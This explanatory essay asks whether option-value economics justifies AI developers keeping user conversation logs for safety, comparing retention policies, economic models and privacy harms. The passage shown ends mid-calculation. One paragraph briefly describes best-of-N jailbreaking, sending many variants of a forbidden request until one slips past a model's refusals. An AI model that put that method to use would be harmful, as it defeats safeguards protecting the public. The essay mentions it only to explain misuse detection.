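# Does option value justify AI developers in keeping user conversation logs for future safety analysis?

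## What do AI developers keep of users' conversations, and for how long?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on computers that their developers control, so the developers can store what users type and the replies, and most do. They need the text to show users their past chats. They also use it to improve their models, to find people who misuse them, and to work out what happened when a model has done harm.

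People disagree about whether safety is a good enough reason to keep conversations. One argument for keeping them comes from economics. Nobody can foresee every use of a record or recover it after deleting it, so keeping it has some value. Economists call this option value, the worth of being able to decide later, with more knowledge, whether to use something. But users often write about their health, work or families, and keeping their conversations creates a risk that the text reaches someone they never meant it for. The strength of each consideration depends in part on what developers store, which varies between companies and between products of the same company.

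### What a log contains

A conversation log is the stored text of a user's prompts and the model's replies, with account and time data. The log of a short typed exchange contains little more than the words and a timestamp. A transcript is the record of any model run, including tests and training runs that involve no user.

Current products collect much more than that. The data listed in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (last updated 13 October 2026) include uploaded files and photos, shared screens, recordings of spoken conversations, web page content from the user's browser, and material from connected services such as Search or YouTube history. Google also collects device identifiers and information about the steps its systems take to produce an answer, "like model thinking steps". When Gemini operates other apps on an Android phone, it takes screenshots, which can capture anything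 visible in the app. Google makes location data less precise before storing it with a chat, widening it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users.

Logs can also include a developer's judgements about the conversation. OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are automated systems that label text as harmful or harmless.

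### Storing, training, scanning and reading

Public discussion of chatbot privacy tends to conflate four activities that a developer can carry out separately. A user who turns off one has not necessarily turned off the others.

Storing a chat means keeping its text after the model has replied, while training on it means using that text to adjust how a model replies in future. Google stores "temporary" Gemini chats for 72 hours without training on them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but the data remains in models the company has already trained and in training runs already under way.

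Software scans prompts and replies for signs of prohibited use, and it can do this without keeping a lasting copy of the text. For certain business customers, Anthropic normally stores neither prompts nor replies but still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

Human reviewers may read conversations even when users have opted out of training. Microsoft lets users of its Copilot assistant opt out of training but not out of human review, which it considers necessary for investigating suspected violations of its code of conduct. Google has human reviewers look at some chats for safety reasons even when the user has turned off "Keep activity", the setting that controls both saved history and training.

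### Retention periods for consumer accounts

The table shows how long four developers keep logs from personal accounts before deleting them (the retention period). OpenAI's figures come from *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and the others from the Anthropic, Google and Microsoft documents above. A flagged chat is one that an automated system has marked as possibly harmful.

| Developer and date of terms | Ordinary chat | Deleted chat | Chat permitted for training | Flagged chat |
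|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT, about early November 2026 | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days, longer for security or legal reasons | No separate period; a de-identified copy can outlast deletion | No fixed period |
| Anthropic, Claude, July 2026 | No fixed period; the user can delete it at any time | Up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years |
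| Google, Gemini, 13 October 2026 | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or no limit by choice | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed it | As for ordinary chats; up to 3 years after human review | Up to 3 years after human review |
| Microsoft, Copilot, August 2026 | 18 months by default | No deadline given for erasure | No separate period | No separate period |

ChatGPT stores chats indefinitely unless the user deletes them. Google and Microsoft erase old chats unless the user has chosen otherwise, but Google keeps those that a reviewer has seen. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers, so if the user later deletes the chat, the reviewed copy remains.

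Of the four developers, only Anthropic says how long it keeps flagged consumer chats specifically. It deletes the text after two years but may keep a score indicating that the chat looked dangerous for up to five more years, when no one can check the score against the text. Users can also lengthen retention by clicking the thumbs-down button under one of Claude's replies. Anthropic treats the click as feedback and keeps the associated data for five years.

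All of these periods have legal exceptions, and a court can order a developer to keep chats it would otherwise delete, as OpenAI told its users during its dispute with *The New York Times*.

### How business and API terms differ

Companies that pay for AI services get different terms from individuals. Most clearly, developers train on consumers' chats by default but not on business content. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* contains a commitment to this default exclusion for ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Business. Google makes a similar commitment for its Workspace office software, where it also rules out human review without the customer's permission.

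Business terms do not always mean shorter storage. In the Gemini app, an organisation's administrator, rather than the individual user, can choose to have conversations deleted after 3, 18 or 36 months, and the default is 18 months, as it is for consumers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* lists the same periods for flagged chats as apply to consumers, up to two years for the text and up to seven for the scores.

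Developers keep API traffic for the shortest periods. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and enforcement of its rules. Google's period for the Gemini API was 55 days in February 2026, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. On its cloud platform, Google generally logs only prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, for up to 90 days, and customers who have signed a master agreement are exempt by default. Google applies stricter logging to some advanced models.

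According to *Data logging and sharing*, Google also offers API developers up to half off the price of selected models if they let it use their data to improve its products. The discount gives a rough idea of how much conversations are worth to an AI developer for improving its products.

Some API customers negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and replies once it has processed a request. Both OpenAI and Anthropic require prior approval for it. The name overstates the promise somewhat:

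- Anthropic may still store content to comply with the law or to combat misuse, and files that a customer uploads through its Files API stay until the customer deletes them.
- OpenAI retains for manual review any image that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material. It also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent what it calls "severe risk activity".

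Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of storage for conversations with the company's most capable models, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

### The Stanford study of privacy policies

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, Stanford University, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of consumer terms. It covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, six US developers that by some estimates held nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers collected 28 documents, including each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and the subsidiary policies and help pages that a user could reach from that policy or from the chatbot. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, with some from the European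 Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A second team member reviewed each coder's work.

The researchers concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention AI training. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice in the interface of its Nova chatbot, and their summary table lists the company's practice as "Not Specified".

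King and colleagues classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as deleting them periodically. But they also found that all six, including those that delete chats periodically, appear to keep some chat data indefinitely, primarily for trust and safety investigations or quality assessments. They found that the justifications were often vague. Meta, for instance, reserved the right to keep information as long as necessary to "protect our or other's interests".

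The study has limits that its authors acknowledge. It covers a few companies at one point in time, and policies change often. It also examines what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Those disclosures were hard to assemble, and the team had to read six documents for OpenAI alone.

Several terms have changed since May 2025, mostly towards keeping or using more:

- Anthropic had trained on consumer chats only with the user's explicit permission. In September 2025 it switched to training by default with an opt-out, a change that King and colleagues took into account before publication and that Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) brought to a wider audience.
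- Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training when the Stanford team read its policy. By August 2026 it included uploaded files, after steps to remove identifying details.
- On its cloud platform, Google stored suspicious prompts for up to 30 days in September 2025. By November 2026 the limit was 90.

At least one company outside the study has moved in the other direction. In July 2026 SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, promised to delete all the user data it had received up to then. Its coding tool, Grok Build, had been collecting far more data than it needed. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a test in which the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes.

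### Three safety uses and three privacy principles

"Safety" as a reason for keeping logs covers several kinds of work, which require different records. One is detecting misuse by users, ideally while it is happening. Checking each request by itself will miss some misuse. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. The developer can see this pattern only by comparing many requests, so it has to store them for at least a while.

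Incident forensics means using records, after harm or a near miss, to reconstruct what an AI system or its user did. Investigators usually start from a known event and look for the conversations that led to it, but the harm may be discovered only after the retention period has ended.

Researchers use logs to learn how models behave and how people use them, sometimes to answer questions nobody had thought of when the conversations took place. Microsoft, for example, works with outside research organisations that can review Copilot logs to understand how people search for extremist content.

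Three principles of privacy law apply to these logs. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires it to process no more personal data than it needs for those purposes. Storage limitation requires it to keep identifiable data no longer than it needs to for those purposes.

All three depend on how narrowly the developer states its purpose. King and colleagues observed that developers tend to write notices general enough to cover almost any use. Google's list of purposes for Gemini data includes "Develop new services" and "Protect Google, our users and the public". It is hard to say when an old conversation would stop being potentially useful for either purpose.

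## What is option value, and why does it lead firms to keep data?

An old conversation can be valuable to the firm that holds it even if nobody has a use for it now. Economists developed this reasoning in the 1960s and 1970s, in arguments about parks and undeveloped land. Others later applied it to business investment and then to data.

### From parks to factories

The idea of option value goes back to Weisbrod's *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964). He imagined a privately owned park with a unique resource, such as the giant trees of Sequoia National Park. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay, and will close the park if even this income does not cover the costs. Weisbrod argued that closing it could still be a mistake for society, because some people who may never visit would pay something to keep the option of visiting, and the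 owner cannot charge them for it.

He thought that every good has some option value, but that it is usually too small to matter. According to Reiling and Anderson's *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (1980), he expected it to be significant when people buy a good rarely and unpredictably, they cannot store it, and restarting production would be very expensive. In 1967 the economist Long objected that the important condition was the lack of a good substitute. He also argued that economists already counted option value in consumer's surplus, the difference between what people would pay for a good and what they do pay. Reiling and Anderson rejected this second objection but agreed with Long about substitutes. His point about substitutes also applies to data, since a record has little option value if its holder can easily get the same information elsewhere.

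A decade after Weisbrod's article, economists took up a different problem, which was how a planner should treat an irreversible decision when better information is on its way. Arrow and Fisher (1974) addressed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) did so in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* and a second paper. Arrow and Fisher called the value of waiting "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from the concept economists had developed from Weisbrod's. That older concept depends on people's aversion to risk and can be negative, as Fisher (1997) later explained in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Quasi-option value applies even to a planner who is indifferent to risk, and it is never negative. Many economists now call it simply option value, and it is the concept behind the argument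 for keeping data.

Fisher set out the model in its simplest form. A planner can develop a tract of land now or leave it alone and decide again later. Development is permanent. By the time of the later decision, the planner will know what each choice is worth. If P is the future benefit of preserved land, D is the future benefit of developed land, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, then:

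option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The first term describes a planner who learns the benefits before choosing the larger one, and the second describes a planner who chooses at the start, knowing only the averages. The first term is never smaller than the second.

Suppose developed land will be worth 10, while preserved land will be worth 30 with a probability of 0.25 and otherwise nothing. Preserved land is then worth 7.5 on average, so a planner who compares averages would develop. A planner who waits to learn the value of preserved land will get 30 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise, which averages 15. The option value is therefore 5, and waiting is better as long as the planner loses less than 5 by leaving the land undeveloped in the meantime. In this version of the model, the planner must develop all of the land or none. When planners can choose how much to develop, the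 prospect of learning more does not always favour developing less.

Economists who studied business investment reached the same result using a different model. The standard reference is Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*, but *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now yields an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year, and building only if the price has risen, yields an expected $386 in today's money, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86. Waiting also costs the firm a year's income, and if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once. Fisher showed that the land model and the investment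 model are mathematically equivalent.

### Three conditions and a storage example

In its account of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD lists three conditions for this kind of option value: the future is uncertain, one of the choices is irreversible, and the decision maker can learn more by waiting. The decision to keep or delete a record can meet all three. A firm that keeps a record can still delete it next year, but deletion cannot be undone.

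Suppose storing a set of records costs 1, and a use worth 30 has a 0.1 probability of appearing and would cost 5 to carry out. The option to use the records is then worth 0.1 × (30 − 5) = 2.5. This exceeds the storage cost, so keeping the records pays even though nobody knows of a use for them today. It would pay at any probability above 0.04.

The whole 2.5 depends on being able to decide later. If the firm had to commit now to spending the 5, it would expect only 0.1 × 30 = 3 in return, so it would do better to delete the records.

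The value also depends on deletion being hard to reverse. Suppose a firm without the records could collect equivalent ones for 10 once the use appeared. It would still come out ahead by 15, so having kept the originals would save it only 10. The probability of the use appearing is 0.1, so keeping the records would be worth 1, the same as the cost of storage. This example illustrates Long's point about substitutes.

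Greater uncertainty makes the option more valuable if the holder can turn down a bad use. Suppose that the use, when it appears, is equally likely to be worth 90 or −30. The average is still 30, so a firm that had to go ahead regardless would still expect 2.5. A firm that can first find out which case it faces will decline the bad one, and its option is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × (90 − 5) = 4.25. A wider range makes the good outcomes better, while the bad ones still cost the firm only storage. This result applies only to outcomes the holder can refuse, so it does not cover theft of the records or losses to the people in them.

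Pindyck found the same pattern in investment and used it to explain how oil companies behaved in the mid-1980s. Oil prices had fallen, and future prices had become harder to predict. This uncertainty made the right to drill more valuable but drilling itself less attractive, so the companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. A firm that stores large amounts of data and does little with it may be reasoning similarly.

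### Data as a real option

Text is cheap to store. A conversation of 10,000 words takes up about 60 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on a memory stick. Audio recordings and screenshots, which some chatbots also collect, need far more space.

Data is also unusual in that using it does not use it up, which economists call being non-rival. *Data Valuation and Law*, a 2024 article in the *Southern California Law Review*, quotes an analogy from the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti: if physical capital were non-rival, every car worker could use the whole industry's equipment at the same time.

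Non-rivalry raises option value because one stored copy can serve many purposes. Suppose the records in the storage example have ten independent possible uses, each with a 10% chance of appearing. If the firm could use the records only once, the option would be worth about 16, since there is a 65% chance that at least one use will appear. Because the firm can pursue every use that appears, the option is worth 25, while storage still costs 1.

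*Data Valuation and Law* proposes that courts and regulators value data as a "real option", meaning an option to take some business action, as opposed to a financial option to buy or sell an asset. It argues that data has little value by itself but gives its holders choices they would not otherwise have. To show how much a choice can be worth, the article describes a new product with an even chance of earning $10 million or losing $20 million a year for ten years. Launching it would lose the company $50 million on average. If the company can withdraw the product after one year, it expects to gain $40 million, so the right to stop is worth $90 million.

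Under the same framework, a dataset is worth more if competitors have nothing comparable, if it stays informative for a long time, and if its holder can act on it quickly and cheaply. The cost of using the data corresponds to the strike price of a financial option, which is the price the holder pays to exercise it.

Option value is hard to quantify. A precise valuation requires a list of the possible futures, the probability of each, the firm's best response and the resulting profit. Nobody can draw up such a list for records kept in case of an unforeseen use. The probability of 0.1 and the value of 30 in the storage example are assumptions, and a firm that wanted to keep everything could assume larger numbers. Option value also doesn't always make data worth keeping. *Data Valuation and Law* acknowledges in a footnote that holding data can have negative expected value if its permitted uses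 earn little and a leak would be costly.

Most firms don't seem to make this calculation regularly. The article cites a survey in which 38% of large firms frequently used real-options analysis when allocating capital, while 64% used the payback rule, which measures how long a project takes to recover its initial cost. Option value may therefore be better at explaining why keeping data can be sensible than how firms decide whether to keep it. Some may keep old records mainly because sorting and deleting them takes work.

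Firms give up revenue to get data. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, describe free apps as barter, in which customers exchange information for the app. In their model, a new firm may sell at a loss for a time because each sale produces data that will improve its later decisions. Google makes a similar trade explicitly when it gives a discount to API developers who let it use their data.

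### Refusing to delete and refusing to share

Critics who accuse a company of hoarding data may mean that it refuses to delete the data or that it refuses to share it. Option value is a reason for companies not to delete data. Their refusal to share it usually has more to do with competition.

Farboodi and Veldkamp point out that if firms lost nothing by selling data, every firm in a competitive market would sell all its data to all the others. Since this does not happen, they assume that a seller loses a fraction of the value of the data it sells, even though it keeps its own copy. The loss can represent transaction costs, privacy rules, or the market power a firm gives up by informing its rivals.

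Legal disputes about data sharing are often about who can access the data, and much less about how long anyone keeps it. *Data Valuation and Law* describes one case in which the software company CDK Global closed its system to outside firms that had been extracting data from it. One of them, Authenticom, sued, and in 2017 a US appeals court ruled for CDK. By contrast, the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest search engines to give competitors access to search and click data on fair terms, after anonymising any personal data.

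Firms can hoard data by refusing to share it or by keeping it too long, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Compulsory sharing puts more copies of the data into circulation, while a short retention period leaves less to share. Non-rivalry is a strong argument for letting more people use data that already exists, but the dispute over conversation logs is mainly about deletion, and non-rivalry does not show that anyone should keep the data for ten years.

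### How much is old data worth?

If Weisbrod was right that every good has some option value, showing that old records have it does not settle whether to keep them. The amount matters, and the evidence on it is mixed.

Data as a whole is clearly valuable. Using a calibrated model, Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that official figures for US output between 2003 and 2018 should have been 3% to 6% higher each year to account for the data that customers handed over in exchange for cheaper or free products. But their estimate concerns data that firms use to improve their forecasts and run their businesses, so it gives little indication of the value of an old record that nobody has a use for.

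Additional data of the same kind becomes less useful as a firm collects more of it. In the model, a firm's stock of knowledge is the precision of its forecasts, defined as 1 divided by the average squared error. Each new data point adds the same amount of precision but reduces the error by less than the one before. If each point adds 1 unit of precision, going from one point to two cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.5, while going from 100 points to 101 cuts it from 0.01 to about 0.0099. Some events are also unpredictable however much data a firm has. Farboodi and Veldkamp cite a 2019 study by Bajari and colleagues that found diminishing returns empirically.

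They make an exception for research. If firms use data to develop new technologies, and not only to forecast, accumulating data can sustain growth in the model indefinitely. They add that this assumes information from ordinary transactions can lead to such technologies, and they recommend measuring data used for research separately.

Data also loses value as the world changes. Farboodi and Veldkamp derive a formula for the share of a firm's knowledge that becomes obsolete in each period if it learns nothing new:

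share lost = 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω)

Here Ω is the firm's stock of knowledge, σ² is the variance of the new shocks in each period, and ρ measures how strongly present conditions persist into the next period. Suppose ρ and σ² are both 1. A firm whose average squared error is 4 will have an error of 5 in the next period, so it loses 20% of its knowledge. A better-informed firm's error will rise from 1 to 2, so it loses half. In a calmer environment, with a σ² of only 0.1, the less-informed firm would lose just over 2%.

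The rate therefore depends heavily on what the firm is trying to predict. Farboodi and Veldkamp contrast consumers' tastes and locations, which change slowly, with the flow of orders in a stock market, which changes constantly. Accounting rules apply the same rate, about 30% a year, to all data. In earlier work cited in *Data Valuation and Law*, Ehsan Valavi and colleagues concluded that when data loses value quickly, a large stock of old data gives a firm little competitive advantage.

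A more direct test comes from web search. In April 2008 an advisory group of European data protection authorities recommended that search engines keep their logs for less time. Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 that December, and Microsoft's Bing cut its period from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2014) examined whether search results became less accurate after these changes.

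The researchers used weekly data on where people in the UK went after visiting Yahoo, Google or Bing. Someone who goes straight from one search page to another has probably not found what they wanted, so a rise in such visits would suggest worse results. The researchers compared the change in these visits at the search engine that had altered its policy with the change at its competitors over the same weeks. As a check, they repeated the analysis for April 2011, when Yahoo lengthened its retention period again.

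The table gives the estimated effect on each search site's share of visits, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means more repeated searching. The average search site received 0.85% of outgoing clicks.

| Change in retention | 2-month window | 4-month window | 6-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, December 2008: 13 months to 3 | −0.01 (0.12) | −0.12 (0.20) | −0.17 (0.23) |
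| Bing, January 2010: 18 months to 6 | −0.05 (0.04) | −0.04 (0.10) | −0.05 (0.14) |
| Yahoo, April 2011: 3 months to 18 | 0.01 (0.12) | 0.06 (0.11) | 0.07 (0.10) |

None of the estimates differs significantly from zero. After both cuts, repeated searching fell slightly, if it changed at all. Chiou and Tucker concluded that historical data gives a search engine less of an advantage than people often suppose, and they concluded the same in the paper's 2017 version.

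The evidence is weaker for Yahoo than for Bing. The six-month estimate for Yahoo's 2008 cut has a standard error of 0.23, so it is compatible with an increase of more than a quarter of a percentage point, about a third of the average. The study is also less informative about deletion than its title suggests, because the new policies mainly anonymised the logs. Microsoft, for example, promised to remove the internet address attached to each query after six months. The results are therefore mostly evidence about whether older searches are more useful when a company can link them to a particular user or device.

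Chiou and Tucker acknowledge several other limits. Yahoo and Bing both had a smaller share of the search market than Google, and the study could not follow the effects for long. It also measured only the accuracy of search results and did not examine two other possible uses of old logs, preventing fraud and testing new algorithms.

In 2008 Yahoo's privacy chief said 90 days was the minimum time the business needed to keep its logs. In 2011 the company extended the period to 18 months, saying it had to analyse more data on users' behaviour to personalise shopping recommendations and news.

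## Does the argument carry over to conversation logs kept for safety?

Yahoo expected to profit from the older logs it kept. When an AI developer keeps conversations for safety, much of the benefit would go to the public, and much of the risk falls on users. Applied to conversation logs, the option-value argument has four premises:

1. Deleting a log is irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a log can still delete it later.
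2. The developer can decline any use that turns out badly, so keeping a log can cost no more than storage.
3. The developer bears the costs and receives the benefits, so whatever pays for the developer is worth doing overall.
4. Nobody can predict the uses of a log, so nobody can name a date after which it will be worthless.

The conclusion is that developers should keep conversation logs and set no date for deleting them.

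All four premises are reasonable for a manufacturer's records of its own machines, but they are weaker for conversations. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative because nobody has measured most of these quantities.

### Disclosure is irreversible too

A developer that keeps a log preserves its own option to use the text but puts at risk the user's option to keep it secret, because nobody can make a conversation private again after a stranger has read it.

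Environmental economists have studied decisions of this kind. Arrow, Fisher and Henry concentrated on one irreversible step, the loss of a natural resource. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) considered two that "work in opposite directions". Cutting pollution means spending money that society cannot get back, for example on scrubbers for coal plants, which is a reason to wait for better information. Pollution can also do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. Deleting conversation logs is comparable to spending the money, because nobody can recover the lost record, while disclosing them is comparable to the permanent damage.

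In Pindyck's model, society should act once the harm from each unit of pollution reaches a critical level. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets that level where the harm avoided equals the cost of acting. Uncertainty about future harm raises this level by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a 4% interest rate, and harm that has no trend but fluctuates by about 20% a year, γ is 2, so the harm must be twice as large as ordinary analysis requires before acting is worthwhile. By analogy, uncertainty about privacy harm is not enough reason to delete a log at once, and a developer might reasonably wait to find out how dangerous its archive is.

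One weakness in the analogy is that the pollution Pindyck describes does its harm gradually, so people can watch the harm grow and respond, while a breach happens all at once. If a developer learns how sensitive its logs were from a breach, it is too late to prevent the harm.

Economists have no general rule about which kind of irreversibility matters more. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the sunk cost of acting often has a larger effect than the permanence of environmental damage. If that were also true of logs, it would favour keeping them.

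Deleting a log certainly destroys the record, while keeping it only risks disclosure, but that risk accumulates over time. If a log has a 2% chance of disclosure each year, the chance is 18% over ten years and just over 50% over 35. Van Heerde, Anciaux and colleagues wrote in *Exploring personalized life cycle policies* (2007) that storing sensitive data permanently would "inevitably result in privacy violations", and suggested limited retention as a protection. "Inevitably" is accurate if the yearly risk never falls close to zero.

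How long the harm lasts also depends on what the record contains. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu, 2026) models identity theft after breaches. It assumes that stolen records lose about 20% of their usefulness to criminals each month, as people change passwords and cards expire, so only 7% remains after a year. The paper calls the 20% figure arbitrary and suggests that Social Security numbers may stay useful for longer than card numbers. Conversations probably stay useful even longer, because they can include facts people can't change, such as their medical history.

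### A developer cannot decline a theft

According to *Data Valuation and Law*, real options "always have positive value". This is true of the option, but a stored log also carries a liability. A developer can decide not to start a research project or launch a product, but it cannot decide whether someone steals its logs, and it has to comply with a court order unless it contests the order and wins.

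Exposure is the chance that a stored log reaches someone its author did not intend, through theft, court order, sale or internal misuse. If the exposure is 0.02 and users would lose 100 from disclosure, the expected loss is 2, twice the cost of storage in the earlier example. Keeping a log can therefore lead to a greater expected loss than the cost of storing it.

A stored log also gives outsiders an option in the financial sense. A blackmailer who steals a million conversations can ignore the dull ones and use the few that would embarrass someone. A litigant will ask for the logs most likely to help their case. Uncertainty about what an archive contains makes these options more valuable, just as it does the developer's. More varied and unpredictable contents therefore increase both the expected benefit and the expected harm, but the commercial argument includes only the benefit.

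Keeping one person's log may also slightly increase the risk to everyone else. King and colleagues describe stored chats as a valuable target for hackers, and a larger archive is presumably more attractive. They add that chats may reveal more than search queries, especially when someone combines several sessions.

A developer's option to decline a use of the logs also may not protect users, because the uses that would lose the firm money are not always the ones that would harm users. If a use would earn the firm 30 but harm users by 50, a firm that considered only its profits would go ahead. King and colleagues give profiling as a possible example, since years of chats amount to a detailed dossier on a person's experiences and feelings. Having the option to decline does not stop a developer from doing this, though law, reputation or conscience may.

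### The costs and benefits fall on different people

In the storage example, the option to use the records was worth 2.5 and storage cost 1, so keeping them gained the firm 1.5. Suppose now that the records are conversation logs, with an exposure of 0.02 and a loss to users of 100 if disclosure happens. If the firm bears a tenth of that loss, through compensation for example, the results are:

firm's gain = 2.5 − 1 − 0.2 = 1.3

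everyone's gain = 2.5 − 1 − 2 = −0.5

The firm keeps the logs, although the firm and its users taken together would be better off without them.

Suppose the logs also have a 0.1 chance of producing a public safety benefit of 40, perhaps by helping investigators find out how a model caused an accident. This adds 4 to the total, raising it from -0.5 to +3.5. If the firm receives none of the public benefit, its own gain is still 1.3, so it keeps the logs for the same reason as before, even though keeping them is the right decision only when the safety benefit is included. The commercial argument for keeping logs therefore doesn't settle whether the safety argument is correct.

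The table starts from the case with the safety benefit and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Firm's gain | Everyone's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| No safety benefit | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| Chance of the safety benefit is 0.01, not 0.1 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Exposure is 0.06, not 0.02 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Firm bears the whole loss from disclosure | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Firm's option is worth 0.5, not 2.5 | −0.7 | 1.5 |

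The total depends heavily on two small probabilities. With the other numbers unchanged, keeping the logs is worthwhile overall if the chance of the safety benefit is above 0.0125, or if the chance of exposure is below 0.055. Few developers could say with confidence whether their own probabilities meet either condition.

In the last two rows, the firm deletes logs that are worth keeping overall. One of these rows shows a problem with an obvious reform, which is to make developers pay for all the harm that a disclosure causes. A fully liable firm in the example would delete the logs because it would pay for all the harm and receive none of the safety benefit.

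#### How much of the loss do firms bear?

Alkarmi and colleagues give some evidence on the assumption that the firm bears a tenth of the loss. They studied breaches at the card processor Heartland, the retailer Target and the credit bureau Equifax. For each, they compared the typical monthly number of identity theft victims in the United States before and after the breach, and multiplied the increase by the average cost to a victim, including lost time and medical expenses. The table compares these short-term losses with the settlements the firms agreed to.

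| Breach | Settlement | Victims' short-term losses | Settlement as a share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland, 2009 | $107 million | $593 million | 18% |
| Target, 2013 | $18.5 million | $306 million | 6% |
| Equifax, 2017 | Up to $700 million | $264 million | Up to 265% |

A share of one tenth is between those for Heartland and Target. Equifax may have paid more than its victims lost in the short term. But Alkarmi and colleagues' higher estimate of victims' losses, which includes later thefts, is $1.72 billion.

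These numbers are rough. Nearly 74% of victims did not know how criminals had obtained their data, so the researchers inferred the effect of each breach from its timing. The victim survey ran in 2008 and not again until 2012, so the monthly numbers after the Heartland breach appear to be interpolated. The higher estimate for Heartland is hard to believe, since it implies about 172 million victims from 130 million stolen records. Settlements also leave out some of a firm's costs, such as legal fees and lost business, and the estimates of victims' losses count only identity theft. For conversation logs, the omitted harms to victims could be larger than the omitted costs to firms.

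In the example, the firm gains from keeping the logs as long as it bears less than 75% of the loss.

#### Private and public value

Coyle and Diepeveen (2021), in *Creating and governing social value from data*, argue that data often affects people outside any transaction, so its market value differs from its value to society. As a result, firms can accumulate too much data when it harms privacy, and collect or share too little when they cannot charge for its benefits. In interviews about UK transport data, Coyle and Diepeveen learned that organisations sometimes invest in datasets for their option value, meaning possible uses that the organisations cannot yet name. They found no established method for measuring the gap between private and social value.

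One method they propose is to survey people about what data is worth to them, but the answers can depend on the question. In a 2019 study by Cass Sunstein that they cite, the median respondent would pay $5 a month to use Facebook but wanted almost $64 a month to give it up. If views about disclosure differed in the same proportion, users who wanted 100 to accept a disclosure would pay only about 8 to prevent one. The expected loss in the example would then fall from 2 to 0.16, and keeping the logs would be worthwhile overall even without a safety benefit. A survey cannot settle which question to use, because that depends on who is entitled to the log in the first place.

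A firm may also keep too much old data even when nobody's privacy is at stake. Eliaz and Spiegler (2025), in *Monopolistic Data Dumping*, model a monopolist that pays to store data and sells access to it. Some customers want to know about present conditions, such as current demand for a product, and others about long-run averages. The seller cannot tell them apart. It gives everyone the old data but may leave current data out of the cheaper plan, so that customers who need current data will pay the higher fee. Because the old data then has to make the cheaper plan worth buying, the seller stores more of it than would be best for society. AI developers mostly use their logs themselves, so this mechanism may not apply to them. But it is a reason to doubt that data is worth keeping just because a firm chooses to keep it.

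### When should a developer delete a log?

Ira "Gus" Hunt, then chief technology officer of the CIA, gave an extreme version of the argument from unpredictable uses in a 2013 speech. According to HuffPost's *CIA's Gus Hunt On Big Data*, he said the value of information becomes known only when someone can connect it with something that arrives later. He said the CIA's response was to "fundamentally try to collect everything and hang on to it forever".

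If not knowing which records will prove useful is reason enough to keep a record today, it will still be reason enough in ten years, and it applies equally to every record. The premise therefore doesn't limit how many records developers keep or for how long.

A developer can estimate the value of a log's unforeseen uses even though nobody can list them, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. To make this estimate, the developer can record how old logs are when its investigators need them. It should also count the searches that fail because it has already deleted the log, since otherwise the data would understate how useful old logs are.

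With an estimate of how the benefit changes over time, a developer can work out a retention period. It should keep a log until the expected benefit of another month falls to the cost of another month. The benefit includes the chance of finding an unforeseen use, and the cost includes the expected loss from disclosure as well as storage. Suppose the monthly benefit starts at 8 and halves every three months, while the monthly cost is always 2:

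benefit after t months = 8 × (1/2)^(t/3)

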